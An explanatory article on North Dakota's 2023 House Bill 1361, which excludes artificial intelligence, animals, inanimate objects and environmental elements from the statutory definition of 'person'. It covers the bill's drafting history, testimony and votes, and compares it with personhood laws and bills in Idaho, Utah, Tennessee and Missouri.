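# North Dakota's 2023 law excluding artificial intelligence from the definition of "person" (House Bill 1361)

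## What does the North Dakota law say, and what does it do?

House Bill 1361, a North Dakota law of April 2023, changed the general definition of "person" in the state's statutes to exclude artificial intelligence (AI), animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Statutes constantly use the word "person" to set out who may own land, who needs a licence and who can sue, and many don't define it. The general definition applies in those cases. The act amended one entry in the list of general definitions in section 1-01-49 of the Century Code, the state's collected statutes.

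North Dakota law already defined a person as "an individual, organization, government, political subdivision, or government agency or instrumentality". The act added that the word "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) contains nothing else apart from its title and an emergency clause. The House passed the final text by 85 votes to 5 and the Senate by 47 to 0. Governor Doug Burgum signed it on 11 April 2023, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *HB 1361* (2023), and because of the emergency clause it took effect the next day instead of in August.

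The clause has had three subsection numbers, though its wording has not changed. The legislature enacted it as subsection 8. It is subsection 10 in *Other general definitions*, a copy of the section as it stood after the 2023 session, and subsection 17 in the North Dakota Century Code's *General Principles and Definitions*, the current official text. The number rose because the definitions are in alphabetical order and lawmakers added entries ahead of "person". They added "female" and "male" in 2023 and seven more, from "children" to "paper", in 2025, when they gathered scattered definitions into the section.

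### What a legal person is

An entity is a legal person, or has legal personhood, if the law treats it as able to hold rights or bear duties. Human beings are legal persons of the kind called natural persons. Corporations are legal persons for practical reasons, so that a company can own its buildings, sign contracts in its own name, and sue or be sued without every shareholder joining in. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the company thinks or feels. Cities are also legal persons, and so are ships in American law.

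In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, an article on similar laws in Idaho and Utah, Matthew Liebman (2026) sets out the two main theories of legal personhood. The orthodox view goes back to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who in 1909 defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. Gray and the English-language textbook tradition after him accepted that either rights or duties are enough to make something a person. The philosopher Richard Tur called personhood an "empty slot" that anything capable of rights or duties can fill. On this view, an AI system would become a legal person as soon as a legislature or court gave it a right or a duty, whatever went on inside it.

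The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki thinks the orthodox view, which equates being a person with holding rights, fits badly with what lawyers believe about infants and animals. If rights protect the choices of those able to choose, then newborn babies have none, yet courts treat them as persons. If rights instead protect interests, then animals have some, because cruelty laws protect their interest in not suffering, yet American courts have refused to call animals persons.

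Kurki instead proposes the bundle theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of rights, duties and capacities, called "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. The active incidents are the capacity to make contracts or start lawsuits and liability for one's own crimes and wrongs. The passive ones include protection of life and bodily integrity, the ability to own property, the ability to be the victim of a crime, and not being property oneself. A sane adult has all of these incidents. A baby has most of the passive ones and hardly any of the active ones, but is still a person. Conversely, Liebman notes that American law held enslaved people criminally responsible for what they did while generally denying them the status of persons.

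The choice of theory affects how much one thinks a definition like North Dakota's can do. On the orthodox view, a legislature that gave AI systems duties would make them legal persons even if it declined to call them persons. On the bundle theory, the exclusion denies AI only those incidents of personhood that a statute assigns through the word "person".

### The wording and the code's own definitions

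The older sentence of the entry uses the verb "means", so its list is exhaustive, and anything other than an individual, an organization or some part of government is not a person. The same section of the code defines an "individual" as a human being. It defines "organization" more loosely, as a term that includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, limited liability companies and "any legal or commercial entity".

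A computer program is neither a human being nor a government agency, so before 2023 an AI system could have counted as a person under this section only through the last few words of the definition. A lawyer might have argued that a program trading on its own account was a "commercial entity", but the argument would have been weak. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and every earlier item in this list is an arrangement that people set up among themselves. The exclusion rules out that argument and seems to have had little other effect.

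AI had no legal personhood in North Dakota before the act, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, did not think it had. His written testimony, reproduced in the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), quotes an article that describes recognition of AI as a legal person as "not available under current US law" but theoretically possible if a legislature were willing.

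The chapter does not define "artificial intelligence", but a court would rarely need to decide what counts as AI, because a program too simple to qualify would still fall outside the closed list of persons. A harder case would be an investment club whose members have handed every decision to software. The club looks like an organization and the software looks like AI, but the state's code has no rule for separating the two. Most likely, the club would still be a person, with the software as its tool.

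The exclusion of "an animal" is also loosely drafted. Idaho's statute refers to "nonhuman animals", but North Dakota's omits the adjective. Since human beings are animals, the exclusion could be read literally to cover them too. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, because an older sentence in the same subsection names human beings as persons.

More importantly, the section opens by applying its definitions to terms "as used in this code, unless the context otherwise requires or unless otherwise defined". A statute can therefore have its own definition of "person", which overrides the general one where that statute applies. Context can also override the general definition. A companion provision, section 1-01-09, applies a defined word's meaning to other statutes except where "a contrary intention plainly appears". The phrase "this code" limits the definition to the state's statutes, so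 on its face it does not fix the meaning of "person" in the state constitution or in a city ordinance.

### Why a definition is weaker than a ban

Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI and the other listed things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah's 2024 law provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood ..." them. Both are prohibitions that an official would violate by granting personhood. North Dakota's bill also began as a prohibition, but the version that passed only defines the word "person", so it contains nothing for an official to violate.

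A later North Dakota legislature could give AI systems some limited status, such as the power to hold a fund to compensate people they injure, without repealing anything. It could state in a new chapter that "person" there includes a registered AI system, and the terms of section 1-01-49 would let that definition prevail. It could also avoid the word "person" and provide that a registered system may hold property. Idaho's legislature would have to repeal its ban or write an exception to it.

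This matters only so much, because a future legislature can repeal any statute by an ordinary vote. The difference is probably larger for courts. Utah's law expressly prohibits a judge from recognising an AI system as a person under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, whereas North Dakota's only defines a word in the statutes and does not strictly reach such a claim. However, section 1-01-06 of the Century Code leaves no room for common law on a matter where the code declares the law. Opponents of the claim would argue that the code has now declared who is a person. Supporters would reply that it has declared only what "person" means when the code uses the word. The supporters' reading seems better, though a judge might well treat the 2023 act as good evidence of what the legislature wants and reject the claim on that basis.

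Published descriptions disagree on whether the law bans AI personhood. Liebman notes that the act as passed "does not prohibit granting personhood per se", and treats it as a general definition for interpreting statutes. The enacted wording supports this reading. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts North Dakota among four states whose laws all "ban AI legal personhood". AGORA's *North Dakota HB 1361 (2023)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, is closer to the text. Its summary states that AI cannot qualify as a "person" for the purpose of state law, but omits the exceptions for context and for other definitions. The AI Frontiers article is more accurate about practical effect. It expects little immediate change from any of these laws, because AI systems already lacked rights, and argues that their main use is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood.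 That is true of North Dakota's law when the judge is interpreting a statute that uses the general definition.

### Three cases

The outcomes below are inferences from the wording of North Dakota's statutes and court rules.

**An AI agent sues in its own name.** An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without supervision, might sell design work online and sue a customer in a North Dakota court for not paying, with itself as plaintiff. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 17. Plaintiff and Defendant; Capacity* (2011) requires the "real party in interest", meaning whoever holds the right at stake, to bring the action. The rule has specific provisions for minors and incompetent persons, and leaves the capacity of "all other persons" to statute. The agent would therefore need a statute that lets it sue. Since the 2023 law, a statute that lets a "person" sue does not cover the agent unless that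 statute has its own definition of "person" that includes AI.

The agent could not remain the plaintiff, but the claim might well survive. Under Rule 17, a court cannot dismiss a case for having the wrong plaintiff until the right one has had a reasonable time to step in, and the money would presumably be owed to the agent's owner. A six-year-old cannot conduct a lawsuit either, but a guardian can sue on the child's behalf because the child is a person with claims. An AI agent has no claims of its own for a guardian to bring. The result would very probably have been the same in 2022, before the law passed. It could change, since Rule 17 also lets "a party authorized by statute" sue in its own name, and a legislature could authorise AI agents to do so.

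If an AI does something that a criminal statute says "a person may not" do, the 2023 exclusion may not apply, because the criminal title has its own definition of "person". Under the North Dakota Century Code's *General definitions* for that title, "person" includes, where relevant, companies, partnerships and associations, along with any "other legal entity". That definition also covers offences elsewhere in the code, and it is open-ended, since "includes" there means "includes but is not limited to". A prosecutor who wanted to charge an AI system could therefore argue that the general exclusion does not apply.

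A prosecutor who charged an AI system would not get far. An AI system is not a legal entity unless some law makes it one, and the criminal title defines an "act" as "a bodily movement", which is a poor description of anything software does. The prosecutor could more realistically charge the human being or company behind the system, and would have to prove whatever intent or carelessness the offence requires. North Dakota's legislators have since taken a similar approach, treating the user as the offender and the machine as the instrument. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* lists a 2025 act, House Bill 1429, that extended the crimes of harassment and stalking to cover the use of a robot, and included AI in the definition of "robot".

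The general definition matters more outside criminal law. For example, a licensing rule might bar a person from doing certain work without a permit. Read literally, the rule would not apply to an AI system, so a company might argue that its software, not a "person", did the unlicensed work. That argument should fail because the company is itself a person and used the software to do business.

State contract law already treats software in much the same way. The *Electronic Transactions* chapter of the North Dakota Century Code recognises "electronic agents", programs that act without review by an individual, and provides that two of them can form a contract between their parties even if no human being knew of it. The contract binds the parties, and the programs need no legal status. Responsibility is still hard to assign when no human being or company intended the harm or could reasonably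 have prevented it. The 2023 act helps to rule out the AI as the responsible person in such a case, but it does not make anyone else responsible.

A limited liability company (LLC) would still be a person under the law if an AI made its daily decisions. An LLC is a business form that shields its owners from the company's debts, and it counts as a person because it is an "organization". The exclusion applies to the AI, not the company, so the company could go on owning property, signing contracts and suing.

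The AI could not formally be the company's manager, because the *North Dakota Uniform Limited Liability Company Act*, in LegalFix's copy, defines a "manager" as "an individual who is eighteen years of age or more". That excludes software even without the 2023 act. A "member", meaning an owner, need only be "a person", as must the "organizer" who sets up the company. The LLC statute does not define "person", so the general definition applies, and its exclusion of AI keeps AI out of both roles. Of the three cases, the 2023 wording has its clearest effect here, although an AI would have struggled to qualify as a member before.

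Nothing in the 2023 act prevents a human from forming the company, remaining its only member on paper, and following the AI's instructions in everything. AI Frontiers likewise observes that the state exclusion laws in general do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation, and Linda Halsey's case against Idaho's ban rests on the prospect of such companies. The human member would still have whatever duties the LLC statute gives members.

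### Federal law, and the lack of any ruling

North Dakota's definition of "person" does not affect who counts as an author or an inventor, because federal law governs copyright and patents. The leading case on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the picture "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming a system called the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author, and a federal district judge upheld the refusal in 2023.

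The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in 2025, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion rests on the Copyright Act of 1976, which she read as requiring a human being to author the work in the first instance. She left the constitutional arguments aside and added that the rule does not stop people from claiming copyright in work they make with AI, so long as the human, not the machine, is the author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case.

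Thaler had already lost on patents in 2022, when the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a human being. Both rulings depended on the wording of federal statutes, so a state could not change either by granting AI full legal personhood. The article that Christensen quoted to the House committee was about AI inventors, so a North Dakota bill could not address part of the sponsor's concern.

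As of December 2026, no court decision or attorney general's opinion appears to have applied the exclusion to an AI system or to anything else on its list, though an unpublished trial court order would be easy to miss.

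## Why was the bill introduced, and how was it rewritten?

Representative Cole Christensen, a Republican, introduced House Bill 1361 on 12 January 2023 with eleven Republican co-sponsors. Nobody in North Dakota appears to have been seeking rights for an AI system at the time. Christensen said the bill came out of reading, much of it about rivers.

### The sponsor's reasons

Christensen opened testimony to the North Dakota House Human Services Committee on 30 January with the question "What is a person?" and then discussed an article titled "What if nature became a legal person?". The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, had published it in support of rights of nature, the movement to give rivers, forests and other parts of nature legal rights or personhood. Christensen quoted its closing line, a prediction by the writer de Toledo that giving nature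 legal standing would eventually return "rights, powers, and even financial levels" to the Earth. Christensen looked further and found that several rivers already had personhood.

The Forum did publish that argument. Humanize's *‘Nature Rights’ Advances to World Economic Forum* (2020), a hostile post, quotes it at length. In the article's example, a stream with legal capacity could sue in its own name over damage, and the compensation would pay for restoring its ecosystem. Representatives of oceans and forests might also get "a seat alongside the world's other decision-makers". Humanize objected that a stream can't do this itself, so radical environmentalists would speak for it, and poor countries could lose the use of their minerals. The Forum's *Environmental personhood* (2025) reports that a growing list of countries give nature legal status, and that participants at that year's Davos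 meeting wanted indigenous peoples to represent nature.

AI came up in the testimony through the article on AI inventors, which argued that a legislature could make AI a legal person. The judges who ruled against Stephen Thaler's patent claim in 2022 had not addressed that question. They avoided "an abstract inquiry into the nature of invention", according to Law360's *Natural Person Or Not AI Made IP Deserves Protection* (2024).

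Christensen's most immediate worry was Senate Bill 2041, which was already before the same legislature. Subsection 8 defined "person" with a list that ended in "or other legal entity", and Christensen believed these words would redefine the person throughout the Century Code. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2041* (2023) lets people sue over the disclosure, or threatened disclosure, of intimate images of them without their consent. The Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts model statutes for the states, wrote the original in 2018. The act calls the victim an "individual", meaning a human being, and uses "person" for the possible defendant, so the broad definition lets victims sue companies too.

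The fear seems misplaced. The definition applies only "As used in this chapter", and the state's criminal title already used the same phrase.

Christensen still opposed the bill. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) list "Definition of persons" among the topics of the House hearing on 6 March. In the House Judiciary Committee's 10–1 vote, Christensen cast the only vote against the bill. The full House passed it 90–2 the next day, with Christensen and Representative Timmons opposed, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2023). The governor signed it on 14 March with the phrase intact. Christensen's House Bill 1361 did not override the phrase either, because the general definition of "person" does not apply where a chapter has its own. The law therefore does not change the one definition that the testimony singled out.

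### What Christensen told reporters

After the law passed, Christensen gave reporters broader reasons for it. In Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (August 2023), Christensen said that AI had expanded in a year into something nobody could have anticipated, and that unless lawmakers protected the rights of human beings, "all the other partisan stuff doesn't even matter".

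Christensen went much further in the September interview, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). He said that groups like the World Economic Forum were pushing to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures" and leave the courts without authority. He warned that if nobody stopped them, no freedom would be left in 10 to 20 years.

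The article treated this as a conspiracy theory and grouped the North Dakota law with bills from Arizona and Rhode Island. Albert Fox Cahn, a technology researcher at Harvard, told Bloomberg Law that lawmakers were struggling to tell real AI risks from imaginary ones. Amy Spitalnick, head of the Jewish Council for Public Affairs, argued that such legislation helps normalize conspiracy theories. Christensen replied that the purpose was to assert human superiority over digital systems, not to encourage conspiracy theories.

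The critics seem right about the Forum. The passages that Christensen and Humanize quote contain no proposal to abolish a legislature, and giving nature's representatives a seat would add decision-makers without removing any. However, the claim about legislatures does not appear in the written testimony from January, which quotes a real article about an existing movement. The interview therefore does not reliably show what the committee thought it was voting on.

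Bloomberg Law reported that supporters of the bill cited media stories about an AI with a non-voting seat on a corporate board in Singapore and another with a Warner Music recording contract. According to the same stories, humans controlled both AIs and made all the important decisions.

### The other testimony

The House hearing lasted ten minutes and drew only support. The most detailed statement came from Jacob Thomsen of North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action, a faith-based advocacy group. Thomsen argued that personhood gives access to twelve rights in the state constitution's Declaration of Rights, and that these God-given rights belong to "a living biological person". He left the question of corporations to the committee and the sponsor. The act as passed does little to address his argument, because its definition applies to the state's statutes and not, on its face, to the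 constitution.

Thomsen also told both chambers that a Native American tribe in California had granted the Klamath River personhood in 2019 and that a federal judge had overturned this in 2020. Thomsen named no case in the statement and may have confused the Klamath with Lake Erie. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted a bill of rights for the lake in 2019, and a federal judge struck it down in February 2020.

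Several citizens wrote in, and three of them, Shawna Grubb, Thea Holter and Sherri Johnson, used a passage that also appears on a campaign group's page, NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*. It warns that extending human rights to machines, animals or nature would "degrade human dignity" and the rights that people have from God. The shared wording makes the three letters better evidence of an organised campaign than of three people reaching the same view independently. The page also gives a more material reason, claiming that people seeking personhood for bodies of water want it "in order to limit access to natural resources".

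Lisa Pulkrabek's letter was more concerned with AI itself. Pulkrabek expected that machines might want the rights humans have once they knew they were smarter than humans, and asked for a "preemptive law". Thomsen also wanted the bill but held nearly the opposite view, that the question was absurd and such rights would be meaningless to an AI.

Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer from Bismarck, made the most practical argument. He wrote that anyone can copy an AI program as easily as a file, and that if there is "no person and bank account to sue", people can use it to cause harm without liability and its builder escapes any consequences. The concern is that a legal person with no assets could take the blame for the people behind it. This argument doesn't depend on any view about God or the Earth, and it applies even if nobody thinks the AI is conscious.

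On 6 March, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the only known opposition witness, Christopher Dodson, executive director of the North Dakota Catholic Conference. He spoke for about ten minutes, longer than the sponsor, judging by the index of hearing videos at FastDemocracy (2023). The clerk did not record his reasons, and the Conference does not seem to have published any. The clerk listed the hearing's topics as the definition of person, contracts and legal obligations, which suggests that the committee discussed how the bill would affect organisations. Catholic institutions own property and sign contracts, so Dodson may have objected to the bill's treatment of corporations, but this is a guess.

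Andrea Pfennig of the Greater North Dakota Chamber, a business group, gave about a minute of neutral testimony, and the clerk again noted no reasons. Her neutrality seems odd, since the bill would have denied personhood to corporations. The Chamber may have been neutral because legislative staff had prepared an amendment for Christensen, dated the same day, that removed corporations from the bill.

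### The first draft and the trouble with corporations

Under the bill as introduced, an individual's rights were "superior and not equal to" environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and governmental entities. The bill forbade granting any of these "personhood in the state or any right personhood entails". A separate section exempted every municipality, corporation or other entity that state law recognised before the act took effect.

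The exemption protected only existing corporations. A company that incorporated after the act took effect would have had no personhood and so, on a plain reading, no power to own a building, sign a contract or sue. A newly created state agency would have been in the same position. Limited liability companies might not have been affected, since the ban named only corporations, and new businesses would presumably have taken that form instead.

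The ranking of rights also gave judges no indication of what "superior" meant when an individual owed money to a corporation or disputed a tax bill, yet it was to apply "Notwithstanding any other provision of law". The exemption for existing corporations could cover an entity's legal status alone or everything it does, so it is unclear whether they were exempt from the ranking or only from the ban.

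Christensen had anticipated some of this. In his January testimony, he acknowledged that corporations and agencies share certain rights with human beings, and accepted that the committee might want to "amend those out". Some supporters, including Jensen, opposed the exemption. Jensen thought that companies should have no rights as persons, and also feared that an AI program created before the act would qualify for the exemption. That fear was unfounded, since it covered only entities that state law already recognised. The House committee recommended the bill unchanged the next day.

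### The likeness to Idaho's statute

Much of the draft closely follows the personhood ban that Idaho had enacted a year earlier, which Blomquist and Long reproduce in full in *Idaho Legislation*. The table shows both texts alongside the later North Dakota versions.

| | Idaho, 2022 | North Dakota draft, January 2023 | Withdrawn amendment, 6 March | Enacted text, from the amendment of 8 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
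| Form | Personhood ban | Personhood ban | Personhood ban | Definitional exclusion |
| Ranks individuals' rights above the listed things | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it lists | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | Environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations, governmental entities | Environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects | Environmental elements, AI, an animal, an inanimate object |
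| Bars separate rights as well as personhood | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exempts existing entities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Both bans have the heading "personhood status", open with almost the same phrase about other provisions of law, and begin their lists with the same four things in the same order. The most telling match is in the exemptions, which both protect legal status "in or of any municipality" and then name the same further kinds of entity in the same order. Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen "in or of" independently. Most of the differences are changes a drafting office would make, such as "may not" for "shall not" and "before" for "prior to".

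The North Dakota draft was therefore very likely based on either Idaho's text or a model common to both. The wording does not show which one was used or who supplied it, and Christensen's written testimony does not mention Idaho.

The comparison also helps to explain the draft's main defect. Idaho's list omits corporations, so its exemption is little more than a reassurance. North Dakota's sponsors, or their drafters, added corporations and governmental entities to the list but left the exemption largely unchanged. As a result, the exemption was all that protected the state's existing companies from the ban.

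### From ban to definition in one day

The first attempt to fix the bill was amendment 23.0346.02001, which staff had prepared for Christensen. Its only change was to delete "corporations" and "governmental entities" from both sentences. The amended bill would have been close to Idaho's ban, preceded by a ranking of rights.

The Senate Judiciary Committee took up this amendment on the morning of 8 March. After ten minutes of discussion, Senator Janne Myrdal moved to adopt it, then withdrew the motion three minutes later. When the committee met again that afternoon, its chair, Senator Diane Larson, handed out a different amendment, 23.0346.02003, which replaced the whole bill except the emergency clause. The Legislative Assembly's marked-up copy shows the ranking, the ban and the exemption struck through and replaced by the new sentence in the general definition of "person". The committee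 adopted the amendment within two minutes of reconvening, by 6 votes to 0 with one senator absent, and recommended the bill by the same margin.

The clerk noted no explanation for the change, but its appeal is fairly clear. The existing definition already counted organizations and governments as persons, so by adding a sentence excluding AI, the committee removed the problem of new corporations and no longer needed an exemption. It also dropped the ban on separate rights, the strictest part of the draft. Under the January wording, a later legislature that wanted to let AI systems hold property would have had to override that ban even if it never called them persons.

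Some descriptions still fit the January draft better than the act. The Bloomberg Law article of August 2023 refers to a bill "banning legal personhood for AI". The Pet Advocacy Network's *North Dakota Legislative Overview* (2023), which tracked the bill because of its clause on animals, calls it an "Animal Personhood Status Prohibition", though the same entry notes that it amends a definition. The legislature's own staff were more careful, and the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023) says only that the bill "clarifies" what the term "person" does not include.

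### The votes and the emergency clause

Both versions of the bill passed by wide margins. The House Human Services Committee backed the original by 12 votes to 1 on 31 January, with Representative Gretchen Dobervich against. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Journal of the House* (2023) records the floor vote of 2 February as 86 to 7. After about five minutes of debate, most House members had voted for a text that would have denied personhood to future corporations.

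The Senate passed the rewritten bill by 47 to 0 on 15 March, and the House agreed to the changes by 85 to 5 on 3 April. All five opponents were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023), and seven other Democrats voted in favour. The two roll calls show that all five had also voted no in February, while Representatives Dakane and Hanson had switched to yes. The rewriting may have won those two over, though neither gave a reason on the record.

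Sources differ by a day on when Governor Burgum signed the bill. LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023) reproduces the official history, which lists the signature on 11 April and the filing with the Secretary of State on 12 April. NDCAN dates the signing to 12 April, probably because the House recorded the signature that day.

The filing date matters because of the emergency clause. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Effective Dates of 2023 Legislation* (2023) explains that an ordinary law takes effect on 1 August after its filing, but an emergency measure can take effect as soon as it is filed with the Secretary of State. An emergency measure needs the votes of two-thirds of the members elected to each chamber, or 63 in the House and 32 in the Senate. Dozens of bills took effect early in 2023, and the text of House Bill 1361 identifies no actual emergency. The clause made the definition take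 effect less than four months earlier than it otherwise would have. Under the January draft, it would also have brought forward the date after which new corporations could not become legal persons.

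## Which other states have passed or proposed similar laws?

Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have similar laws. Idaho's is the oldest, followed by North Dakota's. Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced exclusion bills and four states have enacted one, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post about the report *Denying Personhood to AI* (Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, May 2026). Exclusion bills deny AI legal personhood or declare that it can't be conscious.

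The bills differ mainly in the kind of clause they use. Idaho and Utah ban AI personhood outright, while Tennessee, like North Dakota, only excludes AI from the definition of "person." Several newer bills would also declare as a matter of law that AI systems are not sentient or conscious, but no state appears to have enacted such a clause.

### Idaho's ban

Tammy Nichols, then a Republican member of the Idaho House, introduced the first version, House Bill 647, in February 2022. It denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Human beings are animals, and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, so the bill could have been read as denying personhood to both. On 1 March, six days after the first hearing, Nichols brought the committee a substitute, House Bill 720, apparently to prevent that reading. It put "nonhuman" before "animals"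 and added the sentence protecting corporations and other existing legal persons.

This sequence, which Liebman reconstructs from the hearings, also helps trace the origin of North Dakota's first draft, which contained nearly the same protective sentence as the Idaho bill. Because Nichols added the sentence to fix a fault in the Idaho bill, North Dakota's drafters probably took it from Idaho rather than from an older model for both bills. They did not adopt the other fix, and their list has plain "animals", as in House Bill 647.

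The Idaho House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. Governor Brad Little signed it on 31 March 2022, and it took effect on 1 July.

Nichols told the House committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything on the list and called the bill "proactive". Nichols later told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared that personhood for farm animals would interfere with its business. Nichols also objected to groups using personhood to keep natural resources out of use. AI came up mostly in a story about a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman regards the sponsors' examples as apocryphal. When Senator Michelle Stennett asked why corporations should be persons if other nonhuman things could not be, Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations.

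Liebman identifies no earlier text that Idaho copied. Florida passed the closest earlier law in 2020, in response to a campaign for two rivers in Orange County. That law bars only local governments from recognising legal rights in plants, animals or bodies of water, and it does not list AI.

### Utah's ban and the bills that copy it

Representative Walt Brooks, a Republican, introduced Utah's House Bill 249 in January 2024. Brooks said the idea came from a constituent and had seemed silly at first. After searching online, Brooks concluded that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". Brooks gave the committee the examples of a river in Brazil, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo and dairy cows.

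Utah's list is much longer than Idaho's. Its eleven categories are AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals, and any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. The last category includes fungi and bacteria.

Utah's law is also more precise about what it forbids than Idaho's, which leaves "personhood" undefined. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or those of "a person other than an individual", so it rules out a status like a corporation's as well as one like a human being's. It binds every "governmental entity", a term that covers the courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases.

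It is less clear whether the ban stops Utah from granting one right on its own. Senator Michael Kennedy, who supported the bill, thought the legislature could still give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. If he was correct, the legislature could also let an AI system hold an insurance fund, for example, without giving it the full set of rights and obligations.

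Much of the opposition concerned the lake. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, including a campaigner for the lake's legal rights and a student who cited a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The House passed the bill 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 20 March 2024.

Utah's drafters may have worked from Idaho's statute. Both texts override other provisions of law in nearly the same words, and both name AI, inanimate objects and nonhuman animals. But Utah's definitions and most of its list are new, so the evidence of copying is much weaker than for North Dakota's draft.

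The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that asks courts to recognise animals as legal persons, challenged the Utah law in January 2025. It argued that the law violates the state constitution, including its separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case on 8 May 2025 as non-justiciable, meaning that a court could not properly decide the dispute, so the constitutional question remains open.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) nonetheless described the case as pending in June 2026. An appeal would explain this, but neither the article nor Liebman mentions one. The article also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it became law, so it may have been out of date about Utah too. The dismissal is the latest ruling either source reports.

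Legislators elsewhere have used Utah's text more than any other state's. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, approved an initiative giving the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, State Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities and called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". According to The Regulatory Review, Abell's bill and bills in South Carolina and Missouri contain Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. Three sets of drafters would not independently have listed astronomical objects, or named both "land" and "real property", so these bills are the clearest case of copying among the exclusion bills.

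None of the three bills seems to have passed. AI Frontiers still counted four exclusion laws on 1 September 2026, after the regular sessions in all three states had ended.

### Tennessee's definition

Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 is the most similar to North Dakota's law. Both amend the general definition of "person" that applies across the state's statutes, and neither forbids anything. The Tennessee bill's definition excludes AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine".

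Tennessee's list contains only machines, leaving out the rivers and animals that make up half of North Dakota's list. The Tennessee wording also leaves less room for dispute, because it covers software programs, including those too simple to count as AI.

The older part of North Dakota's definition was already a closed list. Tennessee's *Senate Bill 837*, as introduced, uses the word "includes" in the older part of its definition, before listing corporations, firms, companies and associations. That word normally leaves a list open, so a lawyer could have argued, though probably without success, that an AI system belonged on it. The exclusion therefore closes a slightly wider gap in Tennessee than in North Dakota.

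When Senator Mark Pody and Representative Michele Reneau, both Republicans, filed the bill in February 2025, it also contained new definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The definition of "human being" covered the unborn from fertilization onward. On 6 April 2026, the Senate adopted an amendment that cut all three definitions and kept only the exclusion from "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025). The summary gives no reason, but a code-wide definition of when a human being begins could easily have turned the bill into a fight about abortion.

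According to FastDemocracy's vote record, the Senate passed the shortened bill the same day by 26 to 6, and the House passed it two days later by 93 to 2. The bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to FastDemocracy's page on the companion House bill (2025).

In a press release from the Tennessee House Republicans, the sponsors pointed to AI chatbots on election ballots, companies with AI chief executives, and suicides among people who had formed attachments to chatbots. Reneau wanted to protect rights that belong to humans, "not databases, computers, or artificial intelligence". Pody wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". The religious argument would have been familiar to the North Dakota committee in 2023. The sponsors' examples all involved things AI products had done or companies had done with them, and none involved the environment.

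Tennessee's law has the same form as North Dakota's, and in both states the Senate arrived at that form by stripping down a larger bill. But the wording suggests a source inside Tennessee. LegiScan's *TN HB2817* (2024) describes a failed bill that would have excluded AI from the definition of "life", with the same list of algorithms, programs, hardware and machines, in the same order, as the Tennessee law. The sponsors' release does not mention North Dakota, and Reneau said that Tennessee had a chance to "lead the nation". A drafter who wants to keep AI out of the word "person" would naturally turn to the state's general definition of it, which is enough to explain the shared form.

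### Bills about AI alone

Missouri's House Bill 1462, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, goes much further than any of the four laws. The bill, which Representative Amato sponsored in 2025, combines all three kinds of clause. It excludes AI from its definition of "person", denies AI "any form of legal personhood", and declares AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law.

It then spells out what follows. The official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, lists these rules:

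- An AI system cannot be a spouse or domestic partner, and any attempt to marry one is void.
- It cannot be an officer, director or manager of a company.
- It cannot own property of any kind. Assets associated with an AI belong to the human being or organisation responsible for it.
- It cannot bear fault. The owner or user who directed it is responsible for the harm it causes, and the developer may be liable if the harm came from a defect.

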